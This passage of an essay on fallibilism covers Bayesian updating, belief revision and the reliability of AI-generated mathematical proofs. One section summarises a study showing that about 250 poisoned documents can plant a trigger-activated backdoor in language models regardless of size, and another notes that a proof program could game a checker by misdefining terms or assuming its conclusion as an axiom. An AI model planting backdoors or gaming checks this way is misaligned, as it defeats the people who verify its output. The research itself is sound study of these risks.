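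These results depend on the assumptions that the reasoner has some idea of what share of the data is honest and that the honest data are not too spread out. If the honest reports ranged from 5 to 50 metres, no tight group would stand out. If the reasoner is unwilling to assume that any of the unverified data are honest, the data are of no use.

### A few documents among billions

Language models learn from more web text than anyone can check. An attacker might add documents that give a model a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. That would make attacks on large models impractical, since they train on more text.

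Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Half of the models received text in proportion to their size. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random, aiming to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

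With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents. When the team gave existing models further training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage, even when clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

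This is consistent with the limit that Kearns and Li proved, under which such a tiny share of corrupted data should allow a tiny error rate, because their limit concerns the average error on ordinary examples. A poisoned model can be almost perfect on average because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, but an attacker who chooses the input can make it fail every time. Clean text may offer little protection, since documents without the trigger provide little evidence about what should follow it. A small set of verified examples would identify the right depth of the lake but would miss the backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

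The study has important limits. Its main attack produced only gibberish, and its largest model was small compared with leading commercial ones. In a separate experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German when triggered, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies give their models before release, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. The study shows that adding clean data is a poor way to prevent a backdoor from forming, but it does not show how many backdoors would remain in a finished product.

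### Proofs that do not depend on their author

A complete mathematical proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader can check each step no matter who wrote it. A drug trial report only describes what happened to the patients, so its reader has to trust that the trial took place.

In practice, readers of ordinary proofs rely partly on the author or on referees, because authors leave out steps and wrong arguments can look right. Lamport and colleagues give a short argument about three generals, then warn readers to be very suspicious of it because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to another paper for a rigorous proof.

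A proof in a language like Lean contains everything the checker needs. If the axioms are sound, the checker will reject any proof of a false statement unless it exploits a bug. The probability q that a false statement would pass is therefore tiny, and 1/q is huge, even if the author is a known liar. People still have to trust the checker, but they can test it separately from the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One mistake therefore made all three wrong, as can happen when newspapers copy the same source.

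Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs, and others corrected claims or clarified hypotheses. The three withdrawals and fourteen revisions make up about 2% of the collection, but that figure is weak evidence of how many errors remain, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day.

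Only about 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, which counts the manuscripts left after the withdrawals. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the part that nobody has formalised. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results may contain errors.

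For an unformalised result, it matters how OpenAI selected what to publish. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose the model solved 350 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 of the 387 results would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten. This supports Sutherland's view that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures don't matter for a formalised result, because the number of earlier attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

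OpenAI had handled an earlier release differently. In August 2026 it published ten results, each with a Lean proof that a machine can recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes. The company took responsibility for their correctness in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that in October, too, OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Mathematicians could then have studied those results without first deciding how far to trust the company or its model.

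### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone still has to check that a formal proof proves the right statement. A program might define "prime" incorrectly and then give a valid proof of a theorem about the wrong numbers. It could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. In *Updates*, the blogger GasStationManager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in separate files and using special programs to compare the finished proofs with them. A registry on the same site lets human experts approve the statements. People still have to read each statement and its definitions, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

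A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a paper together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code did not translate the paper faithfully. The code often imposed stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. Proving a step under stronger conditions does not establish the paper's version of that step.

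Hansen nevertheless believes the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have very strong evidence for the theorem and much weaker evidence for the paper's argument. This matters because they read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and the paper is the version written for people.

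Formal checking also takes time to reach the results a particular mathematician cares about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his area of number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Techno-Science leaves that judgment to specialists.

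If the author keeps a proof secret, readers must again rely on testimony. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outside mathematicians have to base their confidence in the result on how reliable they think OpenAI, its model and the committee are.

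## Fallibilism and the case for it

OpenAI, its model and the committee could all be very reliable, and the unpublished proof could still be wrong. Fallibilism is the view that well-supported beliefs can be false in this way. Philosophers use the word for at least three theses:

- Good justification can support a false belief.
- Every reasoner can err.
- Every belief should stay revisable.

Leite writes in *Fallibilism* that philosophers today mostly use "fallibilism" for a thesis about justification and knowledge, namely that people can know something on evidence that does not guarantee that it is true. Leite adds that nearly all of these philosophers also favour staying open to new arguments.

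These theses need separate support. A reasoner that made no mistakes of its own could still form false beliefs from misleading evidence. The fact that a reasoner can err also does not show that it should reconsider its beliefs. Suppose that 1 of the 1,000 entries in a table is wrong, and a reviewer corrects it but spoils 1% of the right entries. The review replaces one error with about ten. Keeping beliefs revisable is useful only if the reasoner's revisions improve them on balance.

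The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "fallibilism" in the 1890s. He opposed Descartes' plan to build knowledge on premises that nobody could doubt. According to Migotti's *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism* (2018), as early as 1868 Peirce wanted philosophers to imitate the successful sciences and trust many varied arguments more than any single conclusive one. His fallibilism combined a thesis about human error with a recommendation that people stay willing to revise their beliefs.

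Karl Popper based a theory of science on a similar recommendation in 1934. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes the claim. Popper therefore wanted scientists to test their theories severely and to give up a theory that fails instead of patching it up. Refutations are fallible too, since an observer may mistake a white dove for a raven. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, expects many accepted theories in fundamental physics to turn out false, but he still counts them as provisional knowledge.

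### Can anyone be wrong about a necessary truth?

Peirce was less sure that fallibilism applied to mathematics. Mathematical truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false, so it may seem that nobody can be wrong about them. The philosopher Susan Haack examined this problem in 1979. Migotti explains that two obvious ways to state fallibilism fail. The first, that every statement could have been false, implies that there are no necessary truths. The second, that any statement is false for all anyone knows, implies that nobody knows anything.

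Haack's solution was to make fallibilism a thesis about reasoners. In *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, also from 1979, she describes it as a thesis about our liability to error, not about whether the things we believe could have been otherwise. For example, 613 × 7 is necessarily 4,291, but a person who forgets to carry a digit can still believe it is 4,271.

Haack's point even covers beliefs that are true whenever anyone holds them, such as "I exist". Someone may still be able to disbelieve this. People with Cotard's delusion, a rare psychiatric condition, sometimes insist that they do not exist.

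It is harder to say what makes a correct mathematical belief fallible. The usual definition calls a justification fallible if it does not guarantee that the belief is true. But a necessary truth is true whatever the evidence, so any evidence counts as guaranteeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* suggests looking instead at the method that produced the belief. Someone may have learned that 2 + 2 = 4 from a teacher who was unreliable about the rest of mathematics. Trusting this teacher is a method that can produce false beliefs, even though this particular belief cannot be false.

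The answer then depends on how one describes the method. "Believing this teacher about mathematics" often leads to error, while "believing this teacher about 2 + 2" never does. Leite thinks nobody has fully explained what the gap between justification and truth consists of in such cases. But one can see that people make mistakes in mathematics without that explanation.

### Incompleteness produces gaps, not errors

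Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is a weak reason to think that a highly capable reasoner can err. Suppose that a computer prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the theorem implies that the computer misses infinitely many truths, but it never prints a falsehood. Incompleteness alone therefore cannot show that a reasoner is fallible.

Incompleteness creates a risk of error when a reasoner tries to fill the gaps. A computer that answers every question about whether programs accept, and never changes an answer, must be wrong about some programs that stop. A reasoner that adopts new axioms to settle more questions may adopt a false one. A reasoner can avoid both kinds of error by leaving questions open. The second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent reasoner of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but lacking that proof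 is not an error.

### Misleading evidence

Unverifiable sources give a stronger argument, because they can mislead even a reasoner that handles its evidence perfectly. If such a reasoner is well calibrated and has a credence of 0.99 in each of many reports, about 1 in 100 of them is false. More intelligence would not prevent these errors, because the reasoner could have a lower credence in the false reports only if it had evidence that distinguished them from the true ones.

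This argument also applies to evidence that nobody has tampered with. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past observations cannot prove anything about unobserved cases. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) concludes that if people can learn about the world only by induction from experience, and induction never guarantees its conclusions, nobody can rule out error about any fact that could have been otherwise.

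The argument covers only beliefs about the world, because a reader can check a complete proof without trusting its author. Descartes tried to extend the argument to reasoning by imagining a demon that might also make bad reasoning seem good. But the demon shows only that such errors are possible, not how common they are, so it gives no basis for deciding how far below 1 a credence in a theorem should be.

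### A record of error

A reasoner can get some idea of how often it errs from its own record, which includes errors in mathematics. The philosopher D. C. Makinson showed in 1965 how such a record leads to a paradox. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that she made mistakes in earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, although each seems reasonable.

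Suppose the book contains 1,000 statements, each has a probability of 0.999 of being true, and they are independent, so that the truth of one does not change the probability of another. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The author should therefore expect at least one error, even though she should be almost sure of each statement. This calculation depends on independence. If the statements were instead all true or all false together, depending on a single uncertain assumption, the probability that they were all true would be 0.999.

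A reasoner that uses credences avoids the contradiction, since it can coherently have a credence of 0.999 in each statement and only 0.37 in all of them together. The paradox arises for a reasoner that simply believes or disbelieves each statement and also believes everything that follows from its beliefs taken together. Henry Kyburg, whose similar paradox about lotteries appeared in 1961, concluded that a person can rationally believe two statements separately without believing them together.

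The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. He believes each of his answers but also believes that at least one is wrong. If all of his answers are right, this last belief is a contradiction, and the standard laws of probability give it a probability of 0. The belief is still sensible, as is a credence of 0.1 that a digit of π nobody has calculated is a 7. In both cases, the laws require a certainty that the person has no way to reach.

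This argument can also apply to a highly capable reasoner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes of human error such as poor eyesight, lapses of memory, prejudice and limited intelligence. A better reasoner might have none of these, but it is also likely to hold more beliefs. If its error rate is 1 in a million and it has a million independent beliefs, the probability that they are all true is again about 0.37.

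Even a perfect record would not justify certainty. Suppose a reasoner has produced a million results and reliable checks have found no errors. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next result has a probability of 1 in 1,000,002 of being wrong, and the probability that the next million are all right is only about one half. Laplace's rule assumes that every error rate was equally likely to begin with, and someone with good reason to expect a very low rate would calculate a lower chance of error. But no finite record can reduce the probability of a mistake to 0 unless it was 0 from the start.

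### Hume on checking one's own reasoning

Hume made a similar argument about arithmetic in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of addition are certain, but people sometimes misapply them, so a merchant is never completely sure of a long total. A long addition consists of many short ones, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Hume concluded that even the simplest sums are only extremely probable.

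Hume then argued that someone who estimates how reliable their reasoning is may be mistaken about that too, which seems to call for a second estimate, then a third, and so on. He thought each new doubt must lower the original probability until nothing was left. For example, if each doubt multiplied a merchant's credence by 0.9, twenty doubts would reduce it to about 12% of its original value. Hume did not expect to persuade anybody, because he thought human nature stops people from following the argument to its end.

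The argument fails because an estimate may be too low as well as too high. Suppose the merchant has a credence of 0.9 in the total, but suspects that the right credence is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. The average is still 0.9. Doubts about an estimate lower it only if there is reason to think it was too high. Hume's argument therefore supports credences slightly below 1 in arithmetic, but not scepticism.

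### A proof that needed repair

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos retells the history of a famous theorem, including the errors mathematicians made, as a discussion between a teacher and his students. The theorem comes from Leonhard Euler, who noticed in the eighteenth century that if a solid with flat faces has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

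The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy from the early nineteenth century:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. We now have to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Divide every face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. This removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so V − E + F again stays the same.
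4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A student then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. For a picture frame, V − E + F can be 0. Some students deny that these objects are real polyhedra, which saves the theorem by changing what it is about. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. Removing one face of the hollow cube leaves two separate surfaces, which cannot be stretched into a single flat sheet. Cauchy had assumed that every polyhedron can be flattened this way, and the repaired theorem makes this a condition.

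Capable mathematicians had accepted the proof, but both the theorem and the argument were wrong. A proof checker like Lean would have rejected the first step, so formal proofs are much less prone to this kind of mistake. But someone would still have had to define "polyhedron" for the checker, and a definition can leave out cases that mathematicians care about. The record of error is the best of the three arguments for applying fallibilism to a highly capable reasoner, because it covers mathematics as well as the world and shows roughly how much doubt is warranted.

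### "I know it, but I may be wrong"

If people can know things without being certain, it should make sense to say "I know that it is raining, but I may be wrong". In *Elusive knowledge*, David Lewis (1996) objected that talk of fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory". But the alternative seemed to be that people know almost nothing. Lewis preferred fallibilism to that view, but he thought he could avoid choosing between them.

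By his definition, a person knows something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. For example, you can know where your car is without evidence that rules out a theft in the last five minutes, because we can properly ignore that possibility in ordinary conversation. Once we discuss car theft, we can no longer ignore it, so it is no longer true to say that you know, even though your evidence has not changed.

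The definition does not help with mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possibility, so there are no possibilities for evidence to rule out. Lewis accepts that everyone therefore always knows it, although they may not recognise it in a particular wording. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, everyone already knows it in this sense. Lewis sets the problem aside, but mathematicians want to find out whether the conjecture, as worded, is true.

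Fallibilists have two replies to Lewis's objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the sentence about rain to Moore's "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", which is odd to assert but could be true. According to Leite, Jason Stanley instead holds that the sentence is false. In ordinary speech, "I may be wrong" means that what I know leaves the question open, which contradicts my claim to know the answer. Fallibilists only have to accept "I know that it is raining, but my evidence does not guarantee it", which does not sound contradictory.

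Stanley's reply is more convincing. Moore's sentence stops being odd when it is about somebody else, as in "he went to the pictures, but he doesn't believe that he did". But "she knows that it is raining, but she may be wrong" still sounds odd.

### Infallibilism without scepticism

Infallibilists hold that knowledge requires justification or belief that could not have gone wrong. Stewart Cohen wrote in 1988 that philosophers almost universally accepted fallibilism, but McGlynn finds in *Fallibilism* (2019) that this is no longer so. Several philosophers now defend infallibilism while claiming that people know about as much as they think they do.

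Timothy Williamson's version relies on a generous idea of evidence, on which a statement is part of a person's evidence if and only if the person knows it (Kelp, Carter and Simion 2022). Suppose Alice reads a working thermometer and learns that the room is at 20 °C. Her evidence then includes that fact, so it guarantees that her belief is true. Bob, in a colder room, reads a broken thermometer that also shows 20 °C, so he has less evidence than Alice, although he cannot tell.

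Dutant (2016), in *How to be an Infallibilist*, holds that people know exactly what they infallibly believe and should be certain of exactly what they know. Davis (2023), in *A Safe Road to Infallibilism?*, says Dutant's argument starts from the premise that a belief is knowledge only if it is relevantly unlike any false belief. Davis replies that this premise is either trivial or wrong. If being true is enough to make a belief relevantly unlike false ones, every true belief passes the test. If it is not enough, Alice's true belief may fail because it is very much like Bob's false one.

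In a 2018 book defending fallibilism, Jessica Brown argues that infallibilists can avoid scepticism only by making implausible claims about evidence, such as that whatever a person knows is evidence for itself. If somebody asks Alice for evidence that the room is at 20 °C, she can cite the thermometer reading, but "it is at 20 °C" would be a poor answer. Brown also argues that fallibilists can explain the ways of speaking that seem to favour infallibilism. Kelp and colleagues reply in *How to be an infallibilist* (not Dutant's paper of the same title) that infallibilists can avoid some of these claims and that some of those ways of speaking are harder to explain than Brown thinks.

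Brown's objection seems right, but a reasoner that wants to avoid mistakes doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Williamson is right about knowledge, neither Alice nor Bob can tell from the reading alone which of them has it. Under infallibilism, knowledge is immune to error by definition, but reasoners can still be wrong about what they know, so Alice and Bob have the same reasons to check the thermometer.

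### Certain now, revisable later

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought Peirce had conflated two ideas. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he argued that a reasoner can be completely certain of a belief now and still be prepared to give it up later. A chemist analysing a sample takes the atomic weight of carbon for granted and does not treat an error in the accepted figure as a serious possibility. But she may have good reason to stop assuming the figure if it conflicts with her results or with a promising new theory.

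Levi's position describes the working assumptions of an inquiry well, because nobody can investigate everything at once. But it has two problems. First, a credence of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which Bayes' rule can never lower, however small the likelihood ratio, so Levi needs separate rules for giving up beliefs. Second, a person who is certain of each of 1,000 statements must also be certain that all of them are true, so Levi has to reject the author's modest preface, which seems more reasonable than that certainty. It is therefore better to treat certainty as a temporary assumption for a particular task than to assign a credence of 1 to everything one believes.

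### Does fallibilism lead to scepticism?

Sceptics can argue that knowledge requires conclusive justification, that fallibilists admit there is none, and that there is therefore no knowledge. Fallibilists reject the first premise. A belief with a credence of 0.999 is much better supported than one with a credence of 0.5, and a standard that both fail would not capture this difference.

Lotteries are a more serious problem. Most people would say that you cannot know in advance that your ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery will lose, although the probability that it will is 0.999999. But most of what people claim to know about the world is less probable than that. If the small chance of winning prevents you from knowing that you will lose, small chances of error seem to prevent almost all other knowledge too.

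One reply is that knowledge does not depend on probability alone. People say they know their ticket lost after reading the result in a newspaper, even though misprints may be more common than one in a million. The newspaper would probably have printed a different number if the ticket had won, whereas the odds before the draw were the same for every ticket. But philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge that handles all such cases, and Leite thinks this is arguably the most important challenge for fallibilism. A reasoner can still use its credences to make decisions without knowing which of its beliefs count as knowledge.

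Another objection is that nobody can recognise an error without some infallible way to find the truth. Haack answers with an example, which Migotti recounts. She once assumed from the name that the logician Dana Scott was a woman, and changed her mind when she saw him lecture. The man she saw might have been in disguise, but she had better reason to trust what she saw than her assumption about the name.

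Haack can show that she has had a false belief without knowing which belief was right. If she remembers correctly that she once believed Scott was a woman, then either that belief or her present one is false. If she remembers wrongly, her belief about her past is false. So anyone who remembers changing their mind about a fact has had at least one false belief.

### Does fallibilism undermine itself?

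If every belief can be false, the belief in fallibilism can be false too. A fallibilist can still accept fallibilism on good but inconclusive evidence, like any other belief, though this would be a problem for someone who claimed to be certain of it. By contrast, the claim "every belief is false" cannot be true if anybody believes it.

The modest preface is less safe because it can lead to a contradiction. If a reasoner believes "at least one of my beliefs is false" and its other beliefs are all true, then this belief is true if it is false and false if it is true, like the liar sentence. The reasoner can avoid the contradiction by believing only that at least one of its *other* beliefs is false.

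The recommendation to keep every belief revisable also applies to itself. A reasoner may discover that reconsidering a certain kind of belief usually makes the belief worse, as the reviewer did with the table. The reasoner would then have good reason to reconsider such beliefs less often. But it should not make this change permanent, because it might be wrong about how well it revises and could not then correct the mistake.

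## Rules for keeping beliefs open to revision

A reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule can never revise a belief once it is certain of it, because the rule cannot lower a credence of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this updating, called conditioning, in two steps. When a reasoner learns E, it lowers its credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to 0. It then multiplies its other credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. If it was already certain of a statement, every possibility in which that statement is false had a credence of 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

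Unlike certainty, a credence just below 1 can fall substantially in response to evidence. A credence of 0.999999 corresponds to odds of about a million to 1. Suppose a reasoner then gets three independent pieces of evidence, each 1,000 times more probable if the statement is false than if it is true. The first lowers the credence to about 0.999, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, the second to about 0.5, and the third to about 0.001. If evidence flatly contradicted a statement that the reasoner was certain of, conditioning would give no answer, because every credence would fall to 0 and no scaling factor could bring the total back to 1.

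### Reserving 0 and 1

An obvious precaution, which philosophers call regularity, is to give a credence of 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to contradictions. In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended this rule with an argument about bets. Someone who is certain of a statement will pay a full dollar for a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and so cannot gain but might lose. The argument is weaker than the usual one for the laws of probability, in which the loss is certain.

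Regularity fails when there are too many possibilities. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be any number from 0 to 1, and a reasoner spreads its credence evenly over that range. Its credence that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, the length of that interval. The single point 0.5 has length 0, so the reasoner's credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0, even though that idea is neither contradictory nor unreasonable.

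Spreading credence unevenly would not solve the problem. At most one exact value can have a credence above 1/2, at most two can have credences above 1/3, and so on, so one could list all the values with positive credences. By Cantor's theorem, no list contains every number between 0 and 1, so some values must get a credence of 0. David Lewis suggested in 1980 that these values should instead get infinitesimal credences, which are above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Another suggestion is to keep the zeros but still rank "the coin is fair" as more probable than a contradiction. Philosophers dispute both suggestions.

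Most of these zeros do little harm, because evidence can still make the reasoner almost certain that the chance is very close to 0.5. But if the reasoner is ever to conclude that the coin is exactly fair, it must give that hypothesis some credence at the start. Suppose it gives it 0.01 and spreads the rest evenly over the other possible chances. If a million tosses then produce exactly 500,000 heads, the likelihood ratio in favour of a fair coin is about 800, and the credence rises to 0.89. Without the initial 0.01, it would have stayed at 0. A reasoner should therefore give positive credence to every hypothesis it might want to accept later, though it cannot do this for every possible hypothesis.

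Regularity also does not protect against mistakes in logic. A mathematician who took Cauchy's argument about polyhedra for a valid proof might have believed its conclusion was a necessary truth and given it a credence of 1. And regularity conflicts with conditioning, which assigns a credence of 1 to whatever the reasoner learns.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that make a statement E more probable without making it certain. His example was a gambler who looks at a cloudy sky and becomes more confident that a racecourse will be muddy, and therefore that a horse called Mudrunner will win. If the experience changes the credence in E to q, then for any other statement H:

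new credence in H = q × (credence in H given E) + (1 − q) × (credence in H given not E)

The credence in H given E is the credence the reasoner would have in H if it learned E for certain. Jeffrey's rule leaves this credence and the credence in H given not-E unchanged. If q, the new credence in E, is 1, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning on E.

Suppose E is "the laboratory found bacteria in the reservoir" and H is "the water is unsafe". An official's credence in H is 0.9 given E and 0.1 given not E. Her credence in E is 0.2, so her credence in H is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A trusted colleague then phones to say that the laboratory found bacteria, which raises her credence in E to 0.96. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence in H rises to about 0.87. She later discovers that the colleague was reading the results for a different reservoir, and her credences return to 0.2 in E and 0.26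 in H. If she had conditioned on E after the phone call, she would have become certain of E, and no later conditioning could have lowered her credence in it.

Jeffrey's rule does not explain why the discovery should lower her credence in E. Jonathan Weisberg raised this problem in 2009 with an example about a jelly bean that looks red in what turns out to be tricky lighting. Let D be "the colleague is reading the wrong results". Before the call, D was irrelevant to what the laboratory had found, so it was equally probable given E and given not E. Jeffrey's rule leaves those conditional credences unchanged, so D is still irrelevant to E after the call. If the official now conditions on D, her credence in E stays at 0.96, so she has to lower it by a separate judgement.

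A better method is to treat the phone call as the evidence. Suppose that before the call the official had a credence of 0.05 that her colleague would read the wrong results, and thought those results were as likely as the right ones to show bacteria. Conditioning on "my colleague said the laboratory found bacteria" then gives E a credence of 0.96. Conditioning on D as well lowers it to 0.2, with no separate judgement. This method still makes her certain of what her colleague said, though she may have misheard. But mishearing a statement is usually less likely than the statement being wrong. When it isn't, she can apply Jeffrey's rule to her credences about what her colleague said.

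Forgetting causes another problem, because conditioning never lowers a certainty. In an example Frank Arntzenius gave in 2003, a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the sea, its guardians will replace her memories of the journey on arrival with false memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and as she walks through the mountains she is certain of where she is. Once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 0.5, because she would have the same memories either way. Her memories are real, but she can no longer rule out that the guardians replaced them. Michael Titelbaum's version of conditioning allows this drop by letting certainties lapse and returning the traveller to the credences she had before she acquired them.

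### Giving up a belief

People often believe a statement without assigning it a probability, and they need a way to decide what to give up when their beliefs conflict. The best-known theory of how to do this is in *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985). According to *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (Lin, 2022), the theory's standard axioms come from rules that William Harper and Isaac Levi had proposed for changing one's certainties.

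Suppose Carla believes that the museum is closed every Monday and that today is Monday. She then walks past and sees that the museum is open. The theory has three operations:

- **Expansion** adds a belief and removes nothing. If Carla simply adds "the museum is open today", her beliefs contradict each other, and every statement follows from them.
- **Contraction** removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. To give up "the museum is closed today", Carla has to give up either the Monday rule or the date.
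- **Revision** is a contraction followed by an expansion. Carla first gives up "the museum is closed today" and then adds that it is open.

To contract, Carla considers the largest sets of her old beliefs that do not imply that the museum is closed today. One keeps the Monday rule and the other keeps the date. She chooses the better set or, if they are equally good, keeps only the beliefs they share. Her choice depends on a ranking of beliefs that Gärdenfors called entrenchment, and she gives up the least entrenched first. If Carla has just looked at a calendar, she will probably keep the date and give up the rule.

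Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so laws of nature usually outrank single facts. This ranking is reasonable for well-tested laws, but a useful belief can be false. A reasoner that wants true beliefs should also consider the strength of the evidence for each one.

One of the theory's requirements, called Recovery, is that a reasoner who gives up a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then finds out that the book is a novel, so she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery implies that she should again believe Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was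 the novel.

This happens because the theory counts every consequence of a reasoner's beliefs as a belief. The reader therefore also believed "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". That statement does not imply that Cleopatra had a child, so a reader who gives up as little as possible keeps it. One can avoid the problem by applying contraction only to beliefs the reader holds independently, and dropping consequences that have lost their support.

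The axioms for revision are also weak. When Carla finds the museum open, they would allow her to give up every belief except that the museum is open and what follows from that. Later versions protect beliefs that are unrelated to the conflict. Another weakness is that the axioms require Carla to accept any new information, even a friend's joke. In a variant called semi-revision, she adds the new statement to her list and then gives up whichever of the three conflicting beliefs has the least support, which may be the new one. Makinson proposed in 1997 to make certain core beliefs immune to revision, but this would bring back the problem with credences of 1.

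### The dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture, Saul Kripke presented an argument that people should ignore all evidence against what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a parked car:

1. A driver knows that her car is in the parking lot.
2. Any evidence that it is somewhere else is therefore misleading, and she knows this.
3. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading.
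4. So she should disregard any future evidence that her car is somewhere else.

If a car owner's reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like hers being towed away, she should dismiss his report. By the same argument, she should dismiss a phone call from the towing company and even the sight of the empty parking space.

Gilbert Harman replied in 1973 that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, the driver knows that any such report would be misleading. After he speaks, she may no longer know where her car is, in which case she no longer knows that his report is misleading.

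Suppose the driver's credence that the car is in the lot is 0.99, and that Doug would report a towing with probability 0.5 if the car had been towed and 0.001 if it had not. The statement "either Doug will not report a towing, or his report will be misleading" is false only if the car has been towed and Doug reports it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Her credence in the statement is therefore 0.995, mainly because she does not expect a report. Once Doug reports a towing, the statement is true only if his report is misleading, which means the car is still in the lot. Her credence in both the statement and the car being in the lot falls to about 0.17.

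Harman's reply would not help a driver with a credence of 1 that her car is in the lot. She would still be certain after hearing Doug's report, so she would also be certain that the report was misleading. The argument for dogmatism is therefore a good reason not to treat ordinary knowledge as a credence of 1.

Philosophers also dispute the third step. Michael Veber argued in 2004 that people should keep evidence even when they know it is misleading. According to the encyclopedia, intelligence analysts in the Second World War studied German propaganda for clues about shortages and bombing accuracy. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concluded in 2014 that ignoring misleading evidence is only sometimes justified.

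### Should a flawless reasoner doubt its own proofs?

Suppose a reasoner R has just proved that a long number is prime. An engineer then tells R there is a 50% chance that it has a fault it can't detect, which makes half of its conclusions about such numbers false. In fact, R has no fault and its proof is correct. If R took the warning at face value, its credence that the number is prime would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

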